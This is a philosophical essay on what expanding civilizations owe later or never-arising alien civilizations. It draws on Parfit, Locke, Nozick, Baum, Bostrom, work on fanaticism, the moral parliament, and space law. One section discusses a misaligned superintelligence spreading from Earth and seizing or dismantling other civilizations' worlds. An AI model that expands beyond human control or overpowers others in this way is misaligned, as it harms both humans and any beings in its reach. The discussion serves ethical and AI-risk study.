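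A civilization that did not yet exist when others took the space could still have a complaint. The philosopher Derek Parfit gives the example of someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. Leaving the glass there surely wronged the child, even though the child had not yet been born. But the glass injures the child, whereas a later civilization just finds less space than it might have had, so it has a complaint only if it was entitled to more.

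### Non-identity and precluded civilizations

Parfit's non-identity problem, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), makes later arrivals' complaints harder to state. Suppose a country uses up its resources instead of conserving them, and life there is worse a few centuries later. The policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so eventually nobody alive would have existed if the country had conserved. If these later people have lives worth living, the policy has made none of them worse off, yet it still seems wrong.

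The second civilization's history also changes once it learns that the first exists, so the people born there afterwards would not have existed if the first had stayed at home. None of them can complain that they would otherwise have had more space. The civilization as a continuing group perhaps can, just as a nation can regret the loss of a province it lost before any of its present citizens were born.

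A precluded civilization has no members and never becomes a group, so nobody can complain, just as a couple who decide not to have children don't wrong a child. But if only complaints matter, preclusion is blameless. With a head start of 1 billion years, the first civilization leaves a neighbour who may have a grievance, while with 3 billion it leaves no one who could. A civilization that wanted to wrong nobody could therefore send probes ahead to sterilize every planet that had only microbes, which few people would find acceptable.

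If preclusion is objectionable, then, it must be because it makes the world worse, not because it mistreats anyone. *When Mass Suicide Might be Morally Right*, an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, applies Parfit's reasoning about human extinction to superior minds. It concludes that not creating a superintelligence would be a "preemptive existential strike" against it, because its life could be far more valuable than ours. By the same reasoning, precluding an advanced civilization would also be a strike against it.

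Preventing a civilization from ever arising has no victim, so calling it an attack takes the metaphor too literally. Total value does not fall either if the first civilization fills the region with lives that are just as good. In that case, neither individual complaints nor total value gives a reason against preclusion, and anyone who still finds it regrettable has to value something else, such as variety.

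### Principles for dividing space

Principles that people use for land and other resources give different answers for the line between the two civilizations.

| Principle | Head start of 1 billion years | Head start of 3 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| First possession | 1.4 for the first, 0.6 for the second | Everything for the first |
| Locke's proviso | The first may keep 1.4 if 0.6 is enough for the second | Everything for the first, since nobody goes short |
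| Equal shares per civilization | 1.0 each | Everything for the first, unless precluded civilizations count |
| Greatest total welfare | More for whichever uses space better | The first should hold back only if the second would do better |
| Diversity | Some for each | A reason to leave room for the second to arise |

**First possession** is the easiest rule to follow, because the border is where the two sides meet, but it is hard to decide what counts as taking possession. John Locke thought that people come to own unowned things by mixing their labour with them. Robert Nozick asked whether an astronaut who clears a plot on Mars would own the plot, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. A probe that passes through a galaxy touches almost none of it. The rule also rewards haste, because in our example every extra 100 million years of head start moves the border by 40 million light-years.

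**Locke's proviso** is that people may take from what is common only if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. He says that drinking from a river harms nobody if a whole river is left. But the affectable universe is finite, so each galaxy we take leaves less for others. Nozick pointed out that when a resource is finite, a strict proviso forbids taking any of it. Whoever takes the last piece leaves the next person with nothing, which violates the proviso. The second-to-last taker is therefore also at fault, for leaving only a piece that nobody may take, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier taker, including the first.

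A more workable version requires that latecomers have enough for their purposes. A civilization whose goals can be met with limited resources might hardly notice getting 60% of what it would otherwise have had, but one that wanted as many happy lives as possible would lose 40% of them. Locke also argued that a farmer who encloses land adds to the common stock, because cultivated land yields far more than wild land. Similarly, an early civilization could compensate a later one, but only if the later one exists, by giving it knowledge that might be worth more to it than some extra galaxies.

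Equal shares would put the border between two civilizations at the midpoint. But if a third civilization might appear in a billion years, the first two can't know how much to leave for it. They also have to decide what counts as one civilization, a problem that schemes for weighting votes share.

The risk researcher Seth Baum has given the most thorough treatment of **total welfare**. *Universalist Ethics in Extraterrestrial Encounter* (Baum 2010) considers civilizations that give equal weight to value wherever it occurs. *The Ethics of Outer Space* (Baum 2016) calls this view egalitarian and defends a version on which only conscious experience is valuable in itself. Baum concludes that settling space is usually good. The main exceptions are settlements that harm the settlers, or that harm native life more than they help the settlers.

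This test permits some invasions, since settlers who gain enough may push the natives out. It can also require a civilization to give way. Suppose the first civilization creates 1 unit of welfare per billion light-years and the second creates 3. The border at 1.4 billion light-years yields 3.2 units in total (1.4 + 1.8), while giving the second civilization the whole line yields 6. Baum accepts that a less capable civilization might even have to destroy itself to make room.

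Baum also describes a case in which humans value good experiences, which the aliens are better at having, while the aliens value flourishing ecosystems, which humans are better at maintaining. Each side then has a reason to destroy itself for the other's benefit, and they might race to do it first. Baum says this is less absurd than it sounds, because it is a sacrifice for the greater good. But if both succeed, they get the worst result by either standard. They would do much better to talk first and agree that each will produce more of what the other values.

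If each civilization's welfare grows with the square root of its space, an equal split is best, but only slightly. The border at 1.4 gives a total of 1.96 units, compared with 2.00 at the midpoint. The loss of welfare is so small that someone who thinks the later arrival has a strong claim to half would need a reason based on fairness.

### What diversity adds

*On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (Baum and Owe, 2024) asks whether variety is good in itself. In one thought experiment, the universe is about to end and only a small capsule will survive. We can fill it with three objects of different kinds or three of the same kind, and we know nothing else about the objects. Baum and Owe would choose the three different ones, although nobody will ever see them. By this reasoning, a universe with two kinds of civilization is better than a universe with one, all else equal.

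They then imagine a genie that can rearrange the whole cosmos. Maximizing happiness might mean repeating a single pattern everywhere, which would leave very little variety. One of the two would use diversity only to break ties, while the other would accept slightly less of other values to get more of it. In the case of preclusion, which lacked a tiebreaker, diversity favours letting the second civilization arise if both would use the region equally well.

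Valuing diversity doesn't favour giving the second civilization half, however. Each further addition of the same kind contributes less variety, so a few galaxies might provide most of the benefit. Baum and Owe also think that a large collection is more diverse if its kinds come in different amounts, which counts slightly against equal shares. A cruel civilization wouldn't gain much of a claim by being cruel in a new way, either. Baum and Owe tentatively prefer that three people in agony all suffer the same kind of pain.

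Expansion can reduce diversity without taking anyone's planet. In *What Is At Stake?*, Hanson argues that once civilizations meet, each one's influence on the mix of cultures matters most. He hopes humans will have ways of life worth copying, and writes of persuading or forcing others to copy them. Forcing them would wrong them much as an invasion would, because unlike persuasion, it leaves them no choice.

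*Earth-Cosmos Binary* (Baum and Owe 2022), an earlier paper on what to do with the universe, proposes a practical compromise in which settlers would leave preserves around inhabited planets and could divide the rest of the space to serve the values of several civilizations. Because an expanding civilization from Earth might be much stronger than the aliens it met, humans would probably have to build this deference into their expansion from the start. Baum and Owe do not settle how to divide the space or how to compare human values with alien ones.

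Preserves for other civilizations could take up little of the affectable universe. Suppose 1,000 planets there would produce expanding civilizations if left alone, and we leave a sphere with a radius of 100 million light-years unsettled around each. Every sphere would contain more than 4,000 galaxies, but together they would take up only 0.02% of the affectable universe. With 100,000 such planets, they would take up 2.2%. Choosing which planets to protect would be harder, because we can't tell which living planets would produce a civilization. If simple life is very common, putting a sphere this large around every planet that has it would leave nothing to settle.

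### Critics of expansion and three replies

The best-known critics of space expansion worry mainly about our own descendants. In *Space Colonization and Suffering Risks* (2018), the philosopher Émile Torres argued that settlers would evolve into many species with conflicting interests, too far apart for any government to keep the peace, and that terrible wars would follow. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling even the solar system would make catastrophe more likely, for instance because technology for deflecting asteroids could also be used to aim them at Earth. Neither argument rests on what we owe aliens, but if Torres is right that nobody could police distant settlers, a civilization can't credibly promise that its settlers will respect preserves.

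Defenders of expansion can answer that empty space has no owner, so taking it robs no one. That is true if the space really is empty, but settlers on Earth have often called land empty when people lived there. Australian law rested on this idea until the High Court rejected it in the *Mabo* case of 1992. Settlers in space could make the same mistake with a civilization that lives quietly or in a form they don't recognize. Even where nobody owns a resource, as with fish in the open sea, it doesn't follow that the first to arrive may take all of it.

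A stronger reply is that restraint may leave the space to a worse claimant. Suppose a region would be worth 1 if we took it and 1.2 if the later arrival did, counting fairness and diversity. If anyone else who took it would create nothing of value, holding back is worthwhile only if the later arrival's chance of getting the region is above 1/1.2, or about 83%. Carlsmith's locusts, which burn whatever they reach, could easily push that chance below the threshold.

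This reply, though, supports guarding the region rather than using it up. An early civilization could keep others out, leave the stars and planets alone, and hand the region over when someone there was ready for it. It might also protect young civilizations from asteroids or from one another, which could leave them better off than if nobody had come.

People have heard promises of guardianship before. After the First World War, the League of Nations let the victors govern former German and Ottoman territories on the ground that the inhabitants could not yet stand by themselves. A guardian, unlike a conqueror, eventually gives the territory back, and an expanding civilization could make its promise to do so more credible by designing its probes to leave when asked. A guardian might also decide that humans are the danger. The Guardian newspaper's headline about *Would contact with extraterrestrials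 benefit or harm humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman 2011) was that aliens may destroy humanity to protect other civilizations.

### Misaligned AI as a harm to neighbours

One way humans could become such a danger is by losing control of an AI that then expands. The argument that this would wrong alien civilizations as well as us appears mostly in online forums. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* (James_Miller and avturchin, 2025) makes this argument most clearly. It argues that if life is common and superintelligence rare, the race to build superintelligence endangers every living world in our region of the universe. James_Miller and avturchin think the result could be trillions of times worse than anything humans have done so far, and that we therefore have an urgent duty to reduce the risk.

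"Trillions" is a guess, and it depends on superintelligence being rare. If it is common, many of our neighbours can defend themselves or have already lost to someone else's AI. But the argument doesn't have to rest on totals. Humans who face the risk from AI may at least benefit if it goes well, whereas distant aliens would bear some of the risk without their consent and with little prospect of benefit. In 1941, an international tribunal held Canada responsible for smelter fumes that had damaged land in the United States, although the smelter's owners had not been trying to hurt anyone. Developers who recklessly released a dangerous AI could likewise wrong its victims, even if the AI itself were not the kind of thing we can blame.

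It is less obvious how much of the harm comes from misalignment. An aligned civilization and a misaligned AI that leave Earth at the same time and speed take the same 1.4 billion light-years, so a later arrival that loses only empty space loses the same amount to either. Anyone who thinks the AI wrongs the later arrival by taking that space must explain why the aligned civilization does not. But a decent civilization could spare inhabited planets, leave preserves and keep agreements, while an AI that only maximizes paperclips has no reason to spare a planet it can overpower.

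An AI aligned with human wishes won't necessarily behave decently either, since humans may be selfish. The 84% estimate gives impartial people a reason to stop a worthless AI from spreading. *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI* discusses that implication, and a reader asks there whether alignment should then mean more than following human values. The reply is that an impartial person who gives weight to something only because humans value it should also give weight to things that only aliens value.

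James_Miller and avturchin propose sending a radio warning now, advising aliens never to run or build anything described in a message from Earth. The warning would reach a civilization a billion light-years away 250 million years before ships travelling at 0.8 of the speed of light. But they expect a hostile AI to spread faster than that, by broadcasting programs that take over any civilization that runs them. The warning would then arrive only as many years ahead of the AI's broadcasts as it was sent before them, perhaps a few decades.

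Baum opposes sending powerful, long-lasting messages until people have studied whether contact would do more good than harm, because nobody can take a signal back. The forum writers answer that any society able to harm us almost certainly already knows that Earth has life. Even if they are right, a warning would not settle our obligations. A factory owner who warns the neighbours before a leak behaves better than one who keeps quiet, but is still responsible for the leak.

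*Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens*, another forum proposal, suggests broadcasting what we know about alignment and promising that, if we align a superintelligence, it will act against any expanding AI it meets that is not aligned with its makers. If many civilizations made this promise, AIs would have less reason to rebel. But loyalty to its makers is a poor test of whether an AI threatens others, since a cruel species' obedient AI would pass and a kind AI that had escaped from that species would fail. Neighbouring civilizations have more reason to ask how an AI treats those weaker than itself.

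## How much weight such stakeholders should carry in strategy now

A company that builds advanced AI has to decide what its systems should value, how long to test them and whom to consult. If other civilizations might have a claim on the result, someone also has to decide how much that claim should influence these choices. The literature contains four broad answers.

One answer is to weight each party by its stake multiplied by the probability that it exists. A 1-in-1,000 chance of harming 10¹⁵ aliens then counts as 10¹² expected victims, over 100 times the number of people alive. James_Miller and avturchin reason roughly this way when they infer an urgent duty from the number of worlds a runaway AI could destroy. A more cautious answer is to give outsiders a small fixed share of votes or resources, however much they stand to lose.

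Others would defer the question. Ord and MacAskill have both argued for a "long reflection", a period in which humanity, once safe from extinction, would work out its values before doing anything irreversible. The last answer is to give outsiders no weight of their own. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligence should do what humans would want if they knew more and had longer to think. Aliens would then count only to the extent that those better-informed humans cared about them.

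### What an attempt to comply is worth

Let *p* be the probability that some party exists and cares what we do. Let *a* be the chance that our attempt to comply with its wishes helps by its lights, and *b* the chance that the attempt harms. If *g* is the size of its stake and *c* is what the attempt costs us, the expected gain is

*p*(*a* – *b*)*g* – *c*.

Suppose a developer considers telling its AI to leave every tenth galaxy untouched, in the hope of pleasing a cosmic host. The developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a host exists and cares, and a 1% chance that the instruction will ever make a difference to the host. The host would welcome the difference if it wants room for later arrivals, but not if it wants every galaxy full of happy lives. With gains measured in years of work by the developer's safety team, the results before subtracting the cost are:

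| Chance that the host would welcome the difference | *a* – *b* | Gain if *g* is 1,000 | Gain if *g* is 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0098 | 4.9 | 4.9 million |
| 60% | 0.002 | 1 | 1 million |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | –0.002 | –1 | –1 million |

The instruction is worth a year's work at 60% and does a year's worth of damage at 40%. Nobody has evidence that favours either guess. A larger stake only multiplies the result of whichever guess we made, and it adds nothing if *a* equals *b*.

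The top row would suit a different instruction, such as a ban on dismantling inhabited planets. Almost any inhabitants would welcome that, whatever their biology or customs. So the weight we give a party should depend heavily on what we propose to do, since we know roughly how bad it is to lose one's home but don't know what would please a cosmic host.

### Tiny chances of making a difference

In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009), an unarmed mugger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet. Pascal values the money in it at one happy day. He thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has magic powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. By Pascal's own figures, he would lose one happy day and gain an expected 100, so he hands over the wallet.

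*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic in the original Pascal's mugging with plausible facts about the long-term future. A stranger in a pub wants Pascal to buy him a pint, and the case for doing so rests on the minute chance that an everyday act will change the future of humanity. An appeal on behalf of distant civilizations is more like this second mugging, because such civilizations may well exist, but the chance that anything we do now makes a difference to them may be tiny.

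Philosophers call it fanaticism to let tiny chances of enormous value decide what we do. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) defines it as the view that, however good an outcome is, some minute chance of a vastly larger good is better. Most people find this absurd, but it is surprisingly hard to reject. Suppose you can have one good year for certain. You would probably swap it for a 99% chance of a thousand good years, and then accept another 1% cut in your chances for a million years. Each trade like this looks attractive, but after 2,000 of them you have about two chances in a billion of winning an enormous prize, and otherwise get nothing.

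Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory must go wrong somewhere in cases like this. Under a reckless theory, you should make all the trades. Under a timid theory, you may refuse one of them, however large the extra prize and however small the extra risk. Otherwise, you must accept each trade but deny that the last gamble is better than the sure year, which means that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

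*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that avoiding fanaticism has severe drawbacks, one of which is that our choices would depend on remote events we can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. They would depend on alien civilizations in the same way. Suppose we cap the value of the universe at 1 by valuing *V* units of good at *V*/(*V* + 1,000). In an otherwise empty universe, one unit for certain is then better than a 1-in-1,000 chance of 5,000 units. But if distant civilizations have already produced a million units, the gamble adds about five times as much expected value as the certain unit. We would therefore have to estimate how well the aliens were doing even to make choices that don't involve them.

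In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) also concludes that the intuitions against fanaticism are untenable if applied to every case. So it is hard to dismiss other civilizations merely because we have little influence on them. But even a fanatic has to know which act has a tiny chance of doing enormous good rather than enormous harm.

### Not knowing which way an act would count

Pascal could protect himself by becoming more sceptical as the promises grow. In a dialogue by Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, he puts the chance of receiving *x* days of bliss at

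1 / (10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000)).

No promise then has an expected value of more than a millionth of a day. The mugger replies that 2ˣ of his colleagues are silently making the same promise, which makes the expected value unlimited again. Pascal can make his scepticism even steeper, but he admits he has no independent reason for choosing the new formula.

Hiller and Hasan prefer a "many muggers" response. Pascal can discount the mugger's offer if there are many equally unlikely rewards he might get by refusing. For example, another visitor might reward people who keep their wallets. This is the case in which *a* equals *b*, and it fits the instruction about every tenth galaxy fairly well, because a host that wants the galaxies empty is about as easy to imagine as one that wants them full.

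The symmetry is less convincing when we have real reasons that conflict. The philosopher Hilary Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, as opposed to simple cluelessness. Holding a door open is a simple case, because it might cause a war in 300 years but so might letting it close, and we can ignore both possibilities. Telling an AI to respect the norms of older civilizations is a complex case. Those civilizations may be wiser than we are, which suggests that the instruction would help, but they may also be the ones that conquered the most, which suggests that it would do harm.

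We have no grounds for thinking that these two reasons balance exactly, so setting *a* equal to *b* would be as arbitrary as setting the difference at 0.002. A range, such as –0.002 to 0.002, might be more honest. If the stake is 1,000, the gain is then between –1 and 1. If the stake is a billion, it is between minus a million and a million. Higher stakes make the question more important but don't make the answer clearer. Someone who acts only when the whole range is positive would not take up the topic of the tenth galaxies, but could still support the ban on dismantling inhabited planets.

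Bostrom adds that the host might judge our method of deciding as well as the decision. He suggests that a hard maximizing mindset could itself be wrong, and remarks that "Game theory may be morally suspect." If he is right, anyone who uses the formula above may already have made a bad impression. But a host could also look down on people who made such large decisions without considering the probabilities.

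### Leaving it to wiser successors

If we don't know whether an act would help, we have a reason to wait until someone knows. The instruction discussed earlier has a 60% chance of being welcome, a stake of 1,000 and a value of 1 if we act now. Successors who had learned whether the host would welcome it would act only if it would, which is worth 0.6 × 5, or 3. If *m* is the chance that they would be willing to act on what they had learned, waiting is worth 3*m*, which is better than acting now if *m* is above one third.

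At 50%, acting now is worth nothing, so waiting is better however small *m* is. But for the ban on dismantling inhabited planets, acting now is worth 4.9 and waiting is worth 4.95*m*, so waiting is better only if *m* is above about 99%. We therefore have little reason to leave that instruction to our successors.

Bostrom sees some merit in deferral, which would mean preserving our options for using resources, and our willingness to use them for moral ends, until we hear from the host or come closer to knowing what it knows. He thinks the host might accept this if it cares mainly about what a later and more powerful humanity does. His reservation is about whether our successors would be motivated to follow cosmic norms. Better-informed successors should be more likely to follow them if prudence alone is reason enough, but if it takes moral motives, they may not have any. For example, a paperclip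 maximizer could work out exactly what it owed to later arrivals and still take their galaxies.

This is a serious limit on deferral, because whoever builds the first superintelligence may fix its motives for good. They can postpone the question of what we owe to other civilizations, but they have to decide before then whether their AI will care about the answer. An AI that wanted to find out what it owed to others, and to act on what it found, would raise *m* just as well as one built to obey cosmic norms, and it could refuse if the norms turned out to permit torture. So it doesn't follow from the limit on deferral that they should build an AI to obey those norms.

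Deferring the decision also requires stopping others from acting first. If one country spends a century reflecting while another launches probes, the second will make the decision for both. A worldwide ban on launching them would need an authority strong enough to enforce it, and that authority might then delay the decision indefinitely or make it in its own favour.

### Steps that cost little

Some precautions have so little downside, or are so useful, that the case for them depends little on the speculative part of the formula. For example, the first probes could carry instructions to wait for further orders before settling anything, since a delay of a few years would barely shrink the reachable universe.

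An AI could also hold some resources in reserve. Suppose it controls 100 galaxies and has the resource-satiable goal *g*/(*g* + 0.1), where *g* is now the number of galaxies it uses. Setting one galaxy aside lowers its satisfaction by about one part in 100,000. A total utilitarian, who values each galaxy as much as the last, would lose 1%. The reserve would be available for any claim that people had overlooked, including those of digital minds or human minorities, so it could be useful even if there are no aliens.

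Work on making AIs cooperative and on alignment is worth doing even if no other civilizations exist. Alignment matters more relative to survival if others would otherwise take most of our space. For such work, *c* may be negative, because the benefits to humans exceed the cost. The work then only has to avoid harming other civilizations on balance.

Bostrom suggests an even easier step, which is to ask what moral views beings with a different evolutionary origin might reach. Two people in a dispute can similarly benefit from imagining how a disinterested observer would see it. We would be using our own imaginations, so the answers wouldn't be independent evidence. But the exercise could expose a principle that we hold only because it suits us.

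Even steps that require few resources have risks. A probe that accepts new orders could accept them from someone who has no right to give them, and reserved galaxies are of no use to anyone if a fast-expanding civilization consumes them first. Keeping an option open requires defending it, and the defences may take far more resources than the option itself.

### A seat in the moral parliament

Bostrom and Ord devised the moral parliament for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain over what to do. Suppose the cosmic host gets five seats out of 100. Its delegates would lose whenever the others united against them. But many of the others would care little about distant galaxies, so the host's delegates could support them on everything that concerns life on Earth in return for votes to leave some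 of those galaxies alone.

The parliament allots seats by probability, so a host with a 5% chance of existing gets five seats out of 100, however large its stake. If parties were instead weighted by their stakes, and the host's stake were a million times as large as ours, its interests would outweigh ours by about 50,000 to one.

It is hard to decide what a cosmic host's delegates should vote for. In the experiments that put a cosmic host among six delegates, AI models had to supply its opinions. A delegate who admitted not knowing what the host wanted would abstain on most questions and vote only for research and for keeping options open, which delegates for ordinary moral theories may favour anyway. Utilitarian delegates would already represent any alien that could suffer, so extra seats for the host might count the same interests twice. Giving the host a small vote guards against fanaticism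 but doesn't reduce our cluelessness about what it wants.

### Widening whose wishes count

Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's term for what humans would want on reflection. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret (2023) proposes extending it to all present and future sentient beings that an AI could affect. Moret's main examples are animals and digital minds, but the definition would also include aliens within the AI's reach.

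Moret imagines an AI that extrapolates only the wishes of the chief executive of the company that built it. After enough reflection, this person might care about everyone else's interests as much as their own, but most of us wouldn't want to rely on that. If an AI extrapolated only human wishes, animals would depend on human goodwill in the same way, and factory farming suggests they would have more to fear. Aliens would be in a similar position, with the further disadvantage that no human has met one.

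In the wider version, the AI would model each being's mind, estimate what that being would want with more knowledge and time, and act on the wishes that fit together. Moret would include anything with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, and new beings would be added once they existed. If the AI instead tried to please everyone who would exist after it had acted, it could create vast numbers of simple, easily pleased minds whose wishes would outweigh everyone else's.

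But this rule does little for later arrivals. They would get a say only once they appeared, when others had already taken the space around them, and a civilization prevented from arising would never get one. Before appearing, later arrivals would have to rely on the goodwill of those who already existed, which is what Moret finds unacceptable in the human-only version.

Another problem is that if every being had an equal say, a single alien civilization with eight trillion members would have about a thousand times as much say as humanity. The AI also couldn't build detailed models of minds it had never observed, so it would have to guess what most of the beings with a say wanted.

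Yudkowsky's reasons for including only humans are partly practical. A human-only rule is simpler, and he thinks it would be unfair for programmers to side with people who care about animals against people who don't. Moret replies that children and people who have never heard of AI have no power over the decision either, yet Yudkowsky includes them. One could answer that excluding some humans would make others fear being next, while excluding aliens threatens nobody who can object today. This explains why a human-only rule might be easier to agree on, but it doesn't make the rule fair to those it excludes.

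Moret doesn't conclude that we should definitely attempt the wider version. An attempt that almost succeeded could do more harm than one that failed completely. An AI that cared about digital minds might create enormous numbers of them and misjudge their suffering. If a programming error reversed its goal, it would work against the wishes of every sentient being. And if other decision-makers strongly preferred the human-only version, campaigning for the wider one could provoke a backlash that left non-humans worse off. These seem like good reasons to start with a modest goal, such as requiring that the AI not cause severe suffering in any being.

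### Who would speak for the host

In practice, anyone who represented the host would be a human or an AI that humans had trained. Herodotus reports that an exiled Athenian family bribed the priestess at Delphi to tell every Spartan who consulted her that Sparta should free Athens. The Spartans eventually sent an army, although they were on friendly terms with the city's rulers. A company or government that claimed to know the host's wishes could gain similar influence. Because it could make that claim just as easily if it were false, the claim alone would not be evidence of what the host wants.

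Appeals to a host's preferences can also obscure choices among humans. Decisions about how fast to develop AI partly involve weighing the interests of patients who need new medicines soon against those of people who would bear the risks of haste. Officials who asked what the host would prefer, instead of weighing these interests, would give neither group a proper hearing. Bostrom tentatively argues that a host would disfavour some delays, but he adds many qualifications and says that his paper is not an all-things-considered assessment. A developer who wanted to avoid regulation could quote the argument without the qualifications.

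These dangers belong in the cost term *c*. Suppose giving the host an official role has a 1% chance of letting some group seize power, which would do 500 units of damage. The expected damage is 5, compared with a gain of 1 in the 60% case. These figures are invented, but this kind of harm has happened many times.

The opposing charge is that all this is human parochialism. Powerful groups have often found it inconvenient to represent outsiders and said that nobody could know what the outsiders wanted. Moret appeals to the democratic principle that everyone affected by a decision has a claim to a say in it. We also have ways of representing those who can't speak for themselves. Courts appoint guardians for infants, and since 2017 the Whanganui River in New Zealand has been a legal person with two official guardians, one nominated by the government and the other by the Māori tribes with interests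 in the river.

But nobody can check on a distant civilization the way people can visit the river and see whether it is polluted, and the aliens can't dismiss a guardian who betrays them. One safeguard would be to accept claims on their behalf only as reasons for restraint in space, and never as reasons to override people's rights or to hurry. This wouldn't stop every abuse, since a country that had fallen behind in the race to other stars might feign concern for later arrivals to hold back its rivals. It would still limit what anyone could gain by falsely claiming to speak for the host.

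The charge of parochialism and the political worry are compatible, because the first concerns whose interests matter and the second concerns who gets to interpret those interests. Someone can believe that an alien's suffering matters as much as a human's and still oppose letting anyone govern in the aliens' name.

### What space law and the SETI principles recognise

International law gives other civilizations no standing. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which only states can join, requires them to explore and use space "in the interests of all countries" and calls this "the province of all mankind". States must have due regard for the interests of the other parties to the treaty, and a state that launches an object is liable for damage to those parties and their citizens. If a probe dismantled an inhabited planet, the treaty would make nobody liable to the inhabitants.

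The Outer Space Treaty could still benefit other civilizations by accident. Article II bars any nation from appropriating the Moon or other celestial bodies by claiming sovereignty, using them or occupying them. Article IX requires states to avoid harmful contamination when exploring, which might protect alien microbes. Article VI makes states responsible for what private organisations do in space, so an AI company couldn't escape these duties by launching its own probes. But Article I leaves every state free to use space, so heavy use could ruin a civilization's surroundings even if nobody claimed to own them.

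Researchers in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) have their own voluntary principles. The first version dates from 1989, a shorter one followed in 2010, and a further revision began in 2022 (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, *SETI Post-Detection Protocols*, 2025). That revision produced the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026). The academy's press release (2026) said that the update had involved more than 350 researchers and practitioners. Garrett and colleagues report that over 350 people were invited to comment on the August 2025 draft, and that 30 responded.

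Under the new declaration, scientists who confirm a detection should promptly inform the public, other scientists and the Secretary-General of the United Nations. Nobody should reply until the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies have considered whether to reply and what to say. The academy's press release describes replying as a decision that belongs to all of humanity. Under the declaration, researchers should also recognise "the interests of humanity in the discovery", but it doesn't mention any interests the senders might have, such as privacy or getting an answer.

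The rule against replying could still protect the aliens as well as us, since it gives people time to think before they do something they can't undo. But the declaration expressly excludes messages people send before anyone detects a signal, and none of its eight principles applies to an AI that sets out to settle other stars.
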